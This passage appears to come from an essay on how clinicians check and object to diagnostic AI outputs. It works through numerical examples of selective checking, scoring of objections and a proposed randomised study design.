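Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples supports showing cases for every possible diagnosis. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which one is closest to the entrance. They predict that drawing only the route to that exit won't help the user much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will, because the user can then compare them. The medical counterpart is a panel showing the most similar past cases for each diagnosis. Comparing cases is less conclusive than comparing routes, though, because two people can measure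 the routes and agree, whereas two radiologists may disagree about which past image is most similar.

Even with an explanation, clinicians cannot verify some outputs at the time they have to decide. For example, whether a cancer patient relapses depends partly on things nobody can know in advance. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the user, rather than by the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Likewise, an oncologist can have good grounds to dispute an 80% risk of relapse even if the patient later relapses, so a test of objections to risk scores would need to follow many patients. Objections to a diagnosis are easier to study when a further scan or biopsy can confirm it.

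### Opening an explanation only after a disagreement

Checking takes time, so clinicians may check explanations selectively. One participant in the HIV care study said they would look at the explanation if the predicted risk differed from their own impression, but if the two matched, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation". The study's mock-up explained its risk levels by listing features, but a clinician could be just as selective about consulting a panel of past patients.

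Opening an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI would save clinicians time on most patients, but it would leave some errors unexamined. Suppose an AI chooses between two diagnoses for 40 patients and is right about 30 of them. Suppose also that a clinician working alone would be right 70% of the time, both for the patients the AI gets right and for those it gets wrong. She would disagree with nine of the 30 right outputs and seven of the 10 wrong ones. She would make the same mistake as the AI on the other three, so she would never open their explanations.

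She would open the explanation for the 16 disagreements. She would finish with 30 correct diagnoses if it always led her to follow the AI, 28 if she always kept her own answer, and 37 if it showed her which of the two was right each time. Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on distinguishing the nine disagreements in which she is wrong from the seven in which she is right. A panel that shows only cases with the predicted diagnosis is poorly suited to this.

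### A test that would score objections

None of the six outcomes in the review by Ud Din and colleagues measures whether clinicians gave relevant reasons for objecting. The ECG study came closer than most to measuring this, because it recorded participants' reasoning as well as their agreement with right and wrong predictions. A fuller test would score both the objections and the decisions that followed.

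A study could use the same 40 patients, with the AI right about 30 and wrong about 10. Each clinician would record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, then accept or reject that output and write down why. Because only two diagnoses are possible, rejecting one means choosing the other. The table compares two imaginary clinicians with one who accepts every output.

| | Accepts everything | Clinician A | Clinician B |
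|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 30) | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 40) | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% | 65% |

Clinician B catches more of the AI's errors than Clinician A and objects more than twice as often, but she makes worse decisions than someone who never objects. With two possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong output adds a correct answer and rejecting a right output removes one, so objecting raises accuracy only if more than half of the objections are to wrong outputs. Five of A's eight objections are to wrong outputs, compared with only eight of B's 20.

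With more than two possible diagnoses, a clinician who rejects a wrong output still has to find the right diagnosis. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is. Alone, one person would be right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI's help, the first reaches 82% and the second 55%, although both reject all its wrong answers.

The value of objecting also depends on how accurate the AI is. Clinician A rejects half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. If she rejected outputs at the same rates with an AI that was right 95% of the time, her accuracy would be 88%, and she would do better to accept everything. At these rates, her objections help only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. A test with many wrong outputs could therefore make an explanation look more useful than it would be with a more accurate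 system.

Specialists who did not know whether the AI was right could then judge whether each written reason was factually accurate and relevant to the diagnosis. "The corner of this vertebra is intact" could meet both criteria, while "I don't trust the software" would fail the second. The specialists could not be completely blind to which display the clinician had seen, because reasons that mention a past case would reveal it.

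Researchers would have to report the scores alongside accuracy, because a relevant reason can support a wrong decision. Suppose the judges accepted six of A's eight reasons and 16 of B's 20. B would score higher, at 80% compared with 75%, but would still have made six more mistakes. Researchers would also need to report missed disease and false alarms separately.

To find out what past cases contribute, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to three groups. One would see only the prediction, another would also see similar cases with the predicted diagnosis, and the third would see the closest cases for both diagnoses. The researchers would then compare how many right and wrong outputs each group rejected.

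Such a test would have to be larger than most of those in the review, where the median study had 10 participants. If the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject rose from 50% to 65%, the test would need about 170 judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If each clinician judged 10 wrong outputs, that would take 17 clinicians per group, or 51 across three groups. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same clinician, or about the same patient, are not independent.
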